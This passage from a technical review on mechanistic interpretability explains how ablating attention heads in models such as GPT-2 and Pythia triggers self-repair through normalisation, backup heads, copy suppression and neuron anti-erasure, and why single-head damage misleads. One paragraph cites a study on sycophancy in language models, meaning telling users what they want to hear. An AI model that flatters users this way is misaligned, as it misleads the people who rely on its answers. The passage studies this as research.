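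Some of the repair happens without any later head or MLP. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer receive the same input, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda still measured self-repair for these heads.

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Call this factor $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ after the ablation. The ablation changes the stream itself by replacing the head's output, and it changes the number by which the model divides. The combined effect on a logit is

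$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

The first term is the repair, which is positive when the residual stream's norm decreases and the original logit is positive. The second term is the expected drop in the logit, slightly rescaled.

Suppose that the correct token leads a rival by 10 logits and that 0.5 of this lead comes directly from one head. With the normalisation fixed, removing the head would reduce the lead to 9.5. If the stream also becomes shorter, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the lead is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so normalisation has restored 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. If the stream became 5% shorter, the lead would return to $9.5 / 0.95 = 10$. Rushing and Nanda saw the stream shorten by about that much when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia 160M.

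The same ratio restores less when the lead is smaller. In the IOI task, the mean lead is 3.56. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 3.06, and multiplying that by 1.02 gives 3.12, which restores only 0.06 of the lost 0.5.

This repair uses no information about the answer. Dividing by a smaller number increases every gap between logits by the same proportion, including any lead a wrong token has, such as "John" over "Mary".

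Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and shortens it more when the head agrees with the other components. If $r$ is the final stream and $h$ the head's output, then without the head the squared length is

$$\lVert r - h\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

This is smaller than $\lVert r\rVert^2$ whenever $2\,r\cdot h$ exceeds $\lVert h\rVert^2$. Because $r$ includes $h$, the condition holds even when the head's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, and fails only if it points far enough against the rest. A head that strongly promotes the correct token usually adds to a stream that already promotes it. Therefore, if we choose the tokens where a head has its largest direct effect, we also choose those where this form of repair is likely to be strongest.

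Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. In places they describe this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise against treating the figure as precise. They clipped each value to between 0% and 100% before averaging, and clipping can produce a positive average from noise alone. If normalisation restored 50% of the direct effect on one token and took away 50% on the next, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 25%.

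### Why the replacement value changes the result

Zero, mean and resample ablation shorten the stream by different amounts. Zero ablation removes the head's output $h$, while resample ablation replaces it with another output, $h'$. If $h'$ is as long as $h$ but points in an unrelated direction, it adds about $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to the squared length. The stream then gets shorter only if $r\cdot h$ exceeds $\lVert h\rVert^2$, which means $h$ must point at least slightly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Zero ablation can shorten the stream without meeting this condition. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the head's output, so it usually shortens the stream less than zero ablation.

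Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on head 11.2 of Pythia 160M, again on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The residual stream's norm fell on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. The choice of method made less difference for one of the last-layer heads in GPT-2 small, where all three changed the normalisation by similar amounts.

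Ablation methods also remove different amounts of a head's direct effect. If mean ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 0.5 to 0.1 and the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.2, which is the 0.4 removed minus the 0.2 fall. Comparing the fall with the original direct effect of 0.5 would give 0.3 instead. Rushing and Nanda often plot the original direct effect as a convenient approximation of the amount removed, which is reasonable only because their resampled outputs have an average direct effect near zero.

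Later components also respond to whatever replaces the head's output. If the replacement is the head's output on another prompt, it may carry a prediction from that prompt, which later heads may copy or suppress. McGrath and colleagues found that results varied substantially between replacement prompts, so they averaged over several. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its value from the unablated run. Holding it fixed prevents repair through normalisation but not repair by later heads and MLPs.

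### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues had found to lower the top token's logit. Suppose that a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head. If an earlier component drove both independently, the neuron would still subtract $0.7x$ after the head was ablated.

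In one experiment, researchers resample-ablated head 10.11 of Pythia 160M, which comes just before the last MLP. For each of the 2% of tokens where that MLP repaired the most, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would not have shown that the neuron lowered it.

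A few neurons could restore a substantial part of a head's effect. When head 30.8 of Llama 7B was ablated, a single one of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the tokens examined. That neuron varied from token to token. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that restored the most on more than 16% of tokens.

These figures may reflect a selection effect. Thousands of neurons change at once, so the one that changes most in the helpful direction will look important even if other neurons cancel its effect. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the leading neurons' shares can add up to well over 100%. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP hardly responded, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that partly cancelled but were not negligible together. They do report that the top few neurons often accounted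 for most of the layer's net repair, though they call this anecdotal.

### Copy suppression and backup heads

Attention heads can also respond by lowering a logit less. In the IOI task, head 10.7 uses copy suppression to lower the logit of "Mary", which the name movers predict. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair this explains. For each head after the ablated name movers, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The head's share of the repair is

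$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

A head whose contribution rises from −2 to −1 logits after the removal is counted as providing 1 logit of repair, although it still opposes the answer. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change in attention heads, which excludes changes in MLPs and normalisation.

The backup heads do the opposite, attending less to a name while the name movers copy it. McDougall and colleagues found this contrast by combining the weights that determine what a name mover writes with the weights that determine where a later head attends. Ablating the name mover therefore weakens suppression and strengthens the backup heads' copying, and both changes raise the logit difference.

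They also tested what the later heads respond to. They took the change that ablation caused in the earlier heads' output and passed only part of it into the later heads' queries, either the part along the correct name's unembedding direction or everything else. For most backup heads, leaving out the unembedding direction made little difference. The negative heads also relied partly on other directions. The explanation that later heads only read the current prediction from the stream is therefore incomplete even for copy suppression, and it doesn't account for the backup heads.

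Heads that suppress tokens can also have backups. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7 on ordinary text, head 11.10 tended to suppress the same tokens more. If head 10.7 was suppressing the correct answer, this response makes removing it less beneficial, which is negative self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's definition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes beyond these particular mechanisms and treats compensation in general as the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

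### Adding up the parts

Rushing and Nanda measured normalisation and erasure with different selections of tokens, so their percentages can't be added together. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair in the IOI task into parts that account for the whole:

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the direct effect that the ablation removes from the logit difference, and $H$ is the fall that remains. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. $R$, $B$ and $N$ can each be negative, which makes the fall larger.

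Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppression heads had lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so 0.32 was already most of what weaker suppression could restore. When twenty or more heads were ablated, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as the suppression heads. Beyond about 140 heads, normalisation slightly increased the damage.

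They then went beyond comparing direct effects. In six Pythia models, they removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect and let the rest of the network respond. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads held at their intact outputs, and again with two copy-suppression heads held as well. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, so a negative number means it rose.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall with all responses allowed | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
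|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Preventing later components from responding increased the damage in every model, so the responses affect the answer and don't merely change how the total is divided among components. When all the responses were allowed, the three smallest models lost nothing on average, so a researcher who looked only at their final output would have concluded that the ablated heads contributed nothing.

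The larger models recovered much less, partly because they had less suppression to release (about 0.2 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.1 in the smallest). Backup heads still responded in the largest model. Holding them fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits, even though the direct effects of all the remaining heads changed by a net of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads may change in opposing directions. They needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive responses at 12 billion parameters and only one at 1 billion.

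They fixed the number of suppression heads at two in every model, which could miss suppression that larger models spread over more heads. Missing it would move some of the repair from $R$ to $B$ without changing the total. The evidence also comes from one task and one trained network of each size, although they found a similar trend in another model family, OPT.

### Does the network have a repair mechanism?

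Rushing and Nanda came to doubt their initial assumption that self-repair serves a purpose, because repair through normalisation follows from arithmetic that the model performs on every prompt. Ablation can also put the network into internal states that no text would produce and that it was never trained to handle. They suspect that other cases of repair may also be by-products.

Head 10.7 performs copy suppression, which is useful on ordinary text because it keeps the model from repeating words too readily. When a prediction weakens, the head suppresses it less, which restores part of the lost logit. Copy suppression is enough to explain this response, so the head needs no mechanism for detecting that another head is missing.

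Backup heads are better candidates for a repair mechanism, since they start to do something they weren't doing before. But Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation based on iterative inference that doesn't need such a mechanism. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several later heads can respond to it. The first of these heads copies the name and writes a second signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal stays in the stream without the second one, and a later head copies the name.

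One experiment gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy the name. So both groups respond to something in the same state, and whatever normally stops the backup heads enters the residual stream between where the name movers read it and where the backup heads do. The experiment amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP between those two points, so it doesn't show that the name movers themselves write the signal that stops the backup heads.

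In another experiment, they added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium shrank, and it shrank further as they added one, three and five times the head's output. This is expected if the head writes a signal that its task is complete and also responds to that signal. But adding a large vector also makes the head's input normalisation shrink everything else in the stream, which could weaken the head without any such signal. Other heads became stronger under the same treatment.

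Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the iterative inference account. In their experience, other components don't seem to compensate for losing previous-token and induction heads, perhaps because some tasks are too basic or too resource-intensive for several layers to attempt in turn. Iterative inference may therefore describe only some heads, and compensation for the loss of one head doesn't show that others have backups.

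It is also unclear why training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues point out that tolerating ablation appears to waste parameters, because no component goes missing in normal use. The before-and-after measurements can't settle this, since they describe a network that is already trained. An experimenter would have to train matched models under different conditions, such as with and without dropout, and compare how much of the same loss each one restores.

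## What a one-head ablation measures

When later components restore 70% of the effect lost by ablating a head, the damage is the remaining 30%. That figure alone isn't enough to work out how much the head was adding. This problem doesn't depend on the details of transformers and already appears in networks with two heads, which are small enough to check every number by hand.

### Networks with two heads

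Suppose one head supplies an amount $a$, another supplies $b$, and the network combines them into $Y$, a score for the correct answer. Ablating a head sets its amount to zero, and the damage is the resulting fall in $Y$.

In the *ceiling network*, $Y = \min(a+b,\,1)$, so the output can't exceed 1. Let $a = b = 1$. The intact output is $\min(2, 1) = 1$. Removing only the first head gives $\min(0+1, 1) = 1$, so the damage is 0. Removing only the second head gives the same result. With both heads removed, the output is 0, so the joint damage is 1. An experimenter who removed the heads only one at a time would conclude that neither did anything.

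If $b$ is only 0.6, removing the first head leaves an output of 0.6. The damage is 0.4, the part of the output that the second head can't supply. The first head could supply the full output of 1 by itself, so the damage understates what it can do. Removing the second head still does no damage.

In the *backup network*, the second head makes up 70% of any shortfall in the first head's output. The total output is $Y = a + b$, where $a$ comes from the first head and $b = 0.7(1-a)$ comes from the second. In the intact run, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Removing the first head reduces $Y$ to 0.7, removing the second leaves it at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0.

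In the *product network*, $Y = ab$ with $a = b = 1$, so removing one head or both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

| Network | Damage without the first head | Damage without the second head | Sum | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, $a+b$, with $a=b=1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ceiling, with $a=b=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling, with $a=1$, $b=0.6$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
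| Product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the first head lowers the output by 1 in both the additive and the product network. That is half of the additive network's output and all of the product network's. So even when nothing compensates for a removed head, the size of the drop doesn't show how well the network can do without it.

### Causes that a single removal misses

An ablation is a counterfactual test of causation. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would happen if the second did, and would not happen if the second did not. Philosophers have known for decades that this test misses some causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem.

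Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one of them had not been thrown. By the counterfactual test, neither rock caused the break. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and the ceiling network with $a = b = 1$ is an example.

Mueller concedes that no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components favor the same answer, their effects usually add, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. But whether effects add also depends on the measure, because accuracy, unlike the logit difference, has a maximum, as in Singh and colleagues' small network.

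Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. This is *preemption*, and Mueller gives backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation would find the first cause but not the backup, which shows up only once the first cause is gone. In the backup network, even the first cause is visible only because the backup is imperfect. If the second head fully restored what was missing, removing either head alone would have no effect.

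Backup heads in GPT-2 small respond more strongly the more the main heads are weakened. Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the main IOI heads in steps of 25%, and the loss from also ablating a known backup head rose steadily, from 0.047 logits with the main heads intact to 0.104 with them fully removed. The same test on matched random heads showed no such rise.

A stricter definition of causation handles preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which allows some variables to stay at their actual values during the test. If we hold the second head in the backup network at its actual output of 0 and remove the first, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the first head counts as a cause. Gupta and colleagues similarly held backup heads at their intact outputs, and measuring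 a direct effect follows the same logic. But this doesn't help with overdetermination. If we keep Billy's throw and remove the other one, the bottle still breaks, so only the two rocks together pass the test.

The product network illustrates *serial dependence*, in which one component relies on another's output. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in this way, so adding up the damage from ablating each type of head separately counts the same loss twice.

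A result can also depend on an intermediate step, and that step on an earlier cause, without the result depending on the earlier cause. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, removing a head can leave the answer unchanged even when the head strongly affects a later component and that component affects the answer.

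Mueller found a gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia 70M. The circuit included a feature in a layer-3 attention output that promotes the next number, but didn't show what activated it, because the published analysis kept only components that changed the final answer. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, earlier features that detect numbers and lists of numbers appeared. An ablation that scores only the final answer can miss such effects on intermediate features.

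### Noising and denoising

The experiments so far remove something from a working run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising* when the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt. They call the reverse, putting something back into a broken run, *denoising*.

For the IOI task, the clean prompt might be the one about John and Mary, and the corrupted prompt might use three unrelated names. To noise head 9.9, the experimenter runs the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt, then measures how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls. Noising is the same operation as resample ablation with a matched prompt. To denoise the head, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt but replaces the head's output with its output on the clean prompt, then measures how far the lead of "Mary" rises.

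The two procedures find different components. In the ceiling network with $a = b = 1$, noising either head has no effect, because the other alone keeps the output at 1. Denoising either head raises the output from 0 to 1. In the product network, noising either head lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising one head leaves it at 0 because the other head is still at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates. They describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

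A late component can look sufficient because earlier components supplied its inputs on the clean prompt, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Pasting the neuron's clean output into a run on random words restores "Prize". The head does nothing useful in that run, but the pasted output already reflects what the head copied in the clean run.

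Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active and also activating it where it is inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears. The recommendation is to use both procedures because each misses a different kind of component.

### The interaction inside the measured effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive exactly how the results of noising and denoising are related. Let $h$ be a head's output on the clean prompt and $h'$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $s$ and $s'$ stand for everything else that reaches the later layers on each prompt, through the skip connection and the other components of the head's layer. If $Y(s,h)$ is the final score, the two procedures measure

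$$N = Y(s,h) - Y(s,h') \quad\text{(noising)}, \qquad P = Y(s',h) - Y(s',h') \quad\text{(denoising)}.$$

Both swap $h$ for $h'$, but noising does so while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and denoising does so while it processes the corrupted one. Subtracting gives

$$N - P = Y(s,h) - Y(s,h') - Y(s',h) + Y(s',h') = I,$$

and therefore $N = P + I$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call $P$ the pure indirect effect, because in that run clean information can reach the answer only through the head. $I$ is the interaction, the amount by which the head's effect changes when everything around it switches from corrupted to clean. The damage from a resample ablation always includes it.

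To check this on the ceiling network with $a=b=1$, treat the first head as $h = 1$, $h' = 0$ and the second as $s = 1$, $s' = 0$. Then

$$N = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad P = 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1,$$

and $0 = 1 + (-1)$. The head can supply the whole output, but the interaction cancels all of it. When $b = 0.6$, the first head has a pure effect of 1 and an interaction of −0.6, which leaves the damage of 0.4. In the product network, a head has a pure effect of 0 and an interaction of 1, so all of its damage of 1 is interaction. Only in the additive network is the interaction zero and the damage equal to the pure effect.

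The identity $N = P + I$ holds for any network, so it says nothing about how large the interaction is in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$I = \delta_h^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_s ,$$

where $\delta_h = h - h'$, $\delta_s = s - s'$, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score. The interaction disappears if the two prompts produce the same activations, or if the later layers respond linearly to the changes.

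The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters a lot. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by noising and by denoising on several tasks and compared the rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On the IOI task it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

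To test interpretability methods, researchers sometimes compile a simple program into transformer weights, so that they know the right answer in advance. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was effectively zero for every pair of component and prompt. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

### Pure effects and interactions in the IOI task

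Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair used three unrelated names. The table gives averages, in logits, for some of the heads.

| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
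| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model but ranks only twelfth by damage. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect, yet removing it from the clean run raises the lead of the correct name by 0.473. It therefore ranks 142nd out of 144 by damage, next to the two negative name movers. The pure effects of the three name movers add up to 4.48, but the damages from removing them one at a time add up to 0.20.

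The interaction pools every way in which the rest of the model alters a head's effect, including backup heads, copy suppression and the final normalisation, so it doesn't show which of them produce the difference. It also differs from self-repair, which compares the change in a logit with the head's direct effect in a single setting.

By contrast, removing S-inhibition or induction heads does a lot of damage, even though they have almost no pure effect. Head 5.5 signals that a name has been repeated. This signal affects the answer only if other heads carry the information that goes with it, which they don't on a prompt with three unrelated names.

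Neither ranking recovers the IOI circuit. The top 26 heads by damage include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads but leave out 9.6, a name mover. The top 26 by pure effect include all three name movers but only one of those nine earlier heads. Both rankings also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than its average.

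On average, GPT-2 small still favors the right name after losing any one of its 144 heads, although it may fail on some individual prompts. Ablating head 8.6 does the most damage on average, cutting the lead of "Mary" by 1.214 logits, from 3.56 to about 2.35.

### Joint damage above and below the sum

Subtracting the separate damages of two heads from their joint damage turns the test for redundancy into a single number:

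$$X_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B .$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term cross-interaction, $X_{AB}$, for the change in the damage from removing either head once the other is already gone. In a network with only two heads, it is the negative of the interaction, so $X_{AB} = -I$. The ceiling network has an interaction of −1 and a cross-interaction of +1, so the same redundancy appears with opposite signs in the two measures.

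In a larger network the two measures can also disagree in substance, because $I$ compares a head with everything else and $X$ compares it with one chosen partner or group. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions, but this alone doesn't show that they stand in for the name movers. Removing the name movers changed the damage from ablating three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by at most 0.02, and raised the damage from ablating the fourth, 10.6, by 0.10.

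Some of the less similar heads responded much more. The damage from removing head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

These results don't contradict the original discovery of the backup heads, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects after mean ablation, and the later study measured total damage after resample ablation. A backup head's direct effect can grow without its ablation doing more damage if other components compensate for its removal. Still, a head can resemble a name mover in what it attends to and copies without being a substitute for one.

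Cross-interactions are negative when one head depends on another's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name. For all 36 pairs, ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. The largest shortfall was 0.503, for heads 8.6 and 5.5.

A positive cross-interaction doesn't always mean redundancy. Removing head 8.6 does 1.214 logits of damage, and removing the negative name mover 10.7 gives an improvement of 1.249, so the separate damages add up to −0.035. The cross-interaction is 0.630, which makes the joint damage 0.595. The two heads have opposite effects, and the joint damage exceeds the sum because head 10.7 does only half as much harm without head 8.6, so removing it helps less. Interpreting a positive $X$ as redundancy therefore requires separate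 evidence that both heads push towards the answer.

The same arithmetic explains why ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. The damage from ablating a group of heads is therefore not a lower limit on the damage from ablating a larger group that contains it.

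Redundancy and serial dependence can occur in the same set of components. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated its early MLPs by replacing each one's output with its average output on prompts where the first year ends in 01. Ablating the second layer's MLP lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the third layer's lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Yet the first layer's MLP had a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three, as expected if those MLPs depend on its output.

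### Opposite uses of "redundancy"

Some researchers use "redundancy" for joint damage below the sum of the separate damages. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a 16-head transformer that identifies the sprays of particles left by top quarks. They zero-ablated its six main heads in pairs. Ablating L0H1 and L0H2 (heads 1 and 2 of the first layer) together caused damage of 0.732, while the damages from ablating each alone added up to 2.244. They call this redundancy, arguing that each head partly compensates when the other is missing. But compensation would make the separate damages small and the joint damage larger than their sum, as in the ceiling and backup networks.

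Serial dependence is a better explanation for many of the other pairs. Rai and Ganguly describe L0H1 as a source that feeds the later heads. When they removed it together with any of the four later heads in the circuit, the joint damage was 0.31 to 0.44 less than the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. A shortfall would also appear if the score were already near its lowest value, because it could not fall much further.

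Neither explanation fits the pair L0H1 and L0H2. The two heads are in the same layer, so neither can feed the other, and their joint damage is less than half of what L0H1 does alone. Each head's separate damage can be calculated from the published sums, and L0H2's is 0.732, the same as the joint figure. In all four pairs of heads that share a layer, the joint damage equals the damage from one of the two heads alone. A program would produce this pattern if masking the second head in a layer undid the mask on the first. The figures can't prove that this happened, but the four pairs need checking because they are also the study's strongest cases of redundancy.

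*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same label to a medical language model, AlphaMed-8B. Ablating a set of attention heads and a set of MLP components together did 24% less damage than the sum of the two separate ablations. The study interprets this as overlap between the two sets, but warns that it comes from a single unreplicated measurement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found the opposite pattern for two types of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing ten heads together changed the output by 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of the separate changes, which the study attributes to "cross-head dependencies". If redundancy means joint damage above the sum, the sycophancy result fits the word better than the medical one.

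Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that using the word consistently would not solve the whole problem. They prove that no single signed score for a pair can distinguish between each member's unique contribution, redundancy, and synergy, their term for effects that need several components at once. In their example, the output is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. All three inputs matter, but some standard scores give every pair a value of zero because no two inputs predict anything without the third.

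They propose measuring a component's gain in every possible context instead, where a context is the set of other components that are running. Let $\pi$ be the gain when none of the others run, $U$ the smallest gain in any context and $L$ the largest. Then

$$\text{redundancy} = \pi - U, \qquad \text{synergy} = L - \pi .$$

In the ceiling network with $a=b=1$, adding a head produces a gain of 1 when the other head is absent and 0 when it is present, so the head's redundancy is 1 and its synergy is 0. In the product network, the gain is 0 when the other head is absent and 1 when it is present, so redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1.

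Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit, which required testing all 1,024 combinations of those heads. For head 9.6, the smallest gain was negative, so including it made the prediction worse in at least one context. That agrees with its negative damage in the noising experiment. But each additional head doubles the number of combinations, so no one could do this for all 144 heads.

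### When the replacement causes the damage

The examples so far assume that setting a head's output to zero only removes what the head was supplying. Suppose instead that a head writes the value 1 on every prompt, and a later layer multiplies another head's signal by that value. Zero ablation wipes out the answer, so the head seems essential. Mean ablation does no damage, because the head's average output is also 1. The head carries no information about the prompt, so all the damage from zero ablation is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

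The choice of replacement can change which components seem to matter. Li and Janson compared several ablation methods on the IOI task against a reference method, which replaces each component's output with the one it produces on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.907 for their own method, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm.

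An average isn't always a neutral value either. Mueller cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, which no prompt produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured how often something similar happens to two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. It placed each replacement on a scale defined by the head's outputs on two matched prompts, with zero at the midpoint. Mean ablation was close to zero for the median prompt pair, but it fell outside the range of natural values for 8% of pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6.

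Replacing a head's output with its real output on another prompt can still produce an unnatural state, because an output that is natural by itself may not fit the rest of the stream. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the set of natural states could have, swapping individual coordinates between those states enough times will produce states outside the set. For example, suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie inside it, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre.

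Damage can also come from a programming mistake. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a common way of coding zero ablation, which zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads. This removes part of every head's output instead of one head's whole output. On a copying task, the damage measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the damage measured by the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

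Even with the correct code, the evidence that the chosen heads were specifically important for copying was weak. The study compared how much ablating them damaged copying with how much it damaged an arithmetic task, then repeated the comparison with random heads. The chosen heads differed only slightly from the random ones ($p = 0.078$), and less in a larger rerun ($p = 0.274$). The study concludes that one-head ablations need a measure that isn't already at its limit, and matched control heads tested on data not used to choose the heads.

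### What to infer from the damage

The IOI results support the thesis that the damage from removing one head doesn't show whether that head is irreplaceable, since the model can usually still do the task after losing the head whose removal does the most damage. The thesis allowed that the damage might show whether a head is active, but it doesn't reliably show that either. Head 9.6 helps to produce the right answer, yet the damage from removing it is negative. In the spoofing example, removing a head that gives later layers no information about the prompt does the largest possible damage.

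| Damage from removing one head | What it supports | What else could explain it | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | With this replacement value, the other components didn't fully make up for the change | The replacement disrupted later layers; other components covered only part of the loss; the head matters only as one step in a chain | Repeat with other replacement values and matched control heads; denoise the head; check whether the answer itself changed |
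| Small | The score changed little while the other components kept running | The head is idle; other components covered for it; its helpful and harmful effects cancelled out; the measure is at a ceiling | Measure the direct effect in the intact run; denoise the head; ablate it together with possible backups |
| Negative | The model scored higher with the replacement than with the head's own output | The head opposes the answer; it supports the answer, but other components more than made up for its loss; the replacement itself favours the answer | Check the signs of the direct and pure effects; repeat with another replacement value |

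## Finding the heads that single ablations miss

If ablating a head alone does little damage, the head may have a backup, and ablating the two together would reveal it. It is hard to know which heads to pair. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair takes 10,296 joint ablations, and testing every group of three takes 487,344. Researchers avoid this search by starting from heads they already know to matter, ablating random groups, or estimating effects from gradients.

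### Conditional co-ablation

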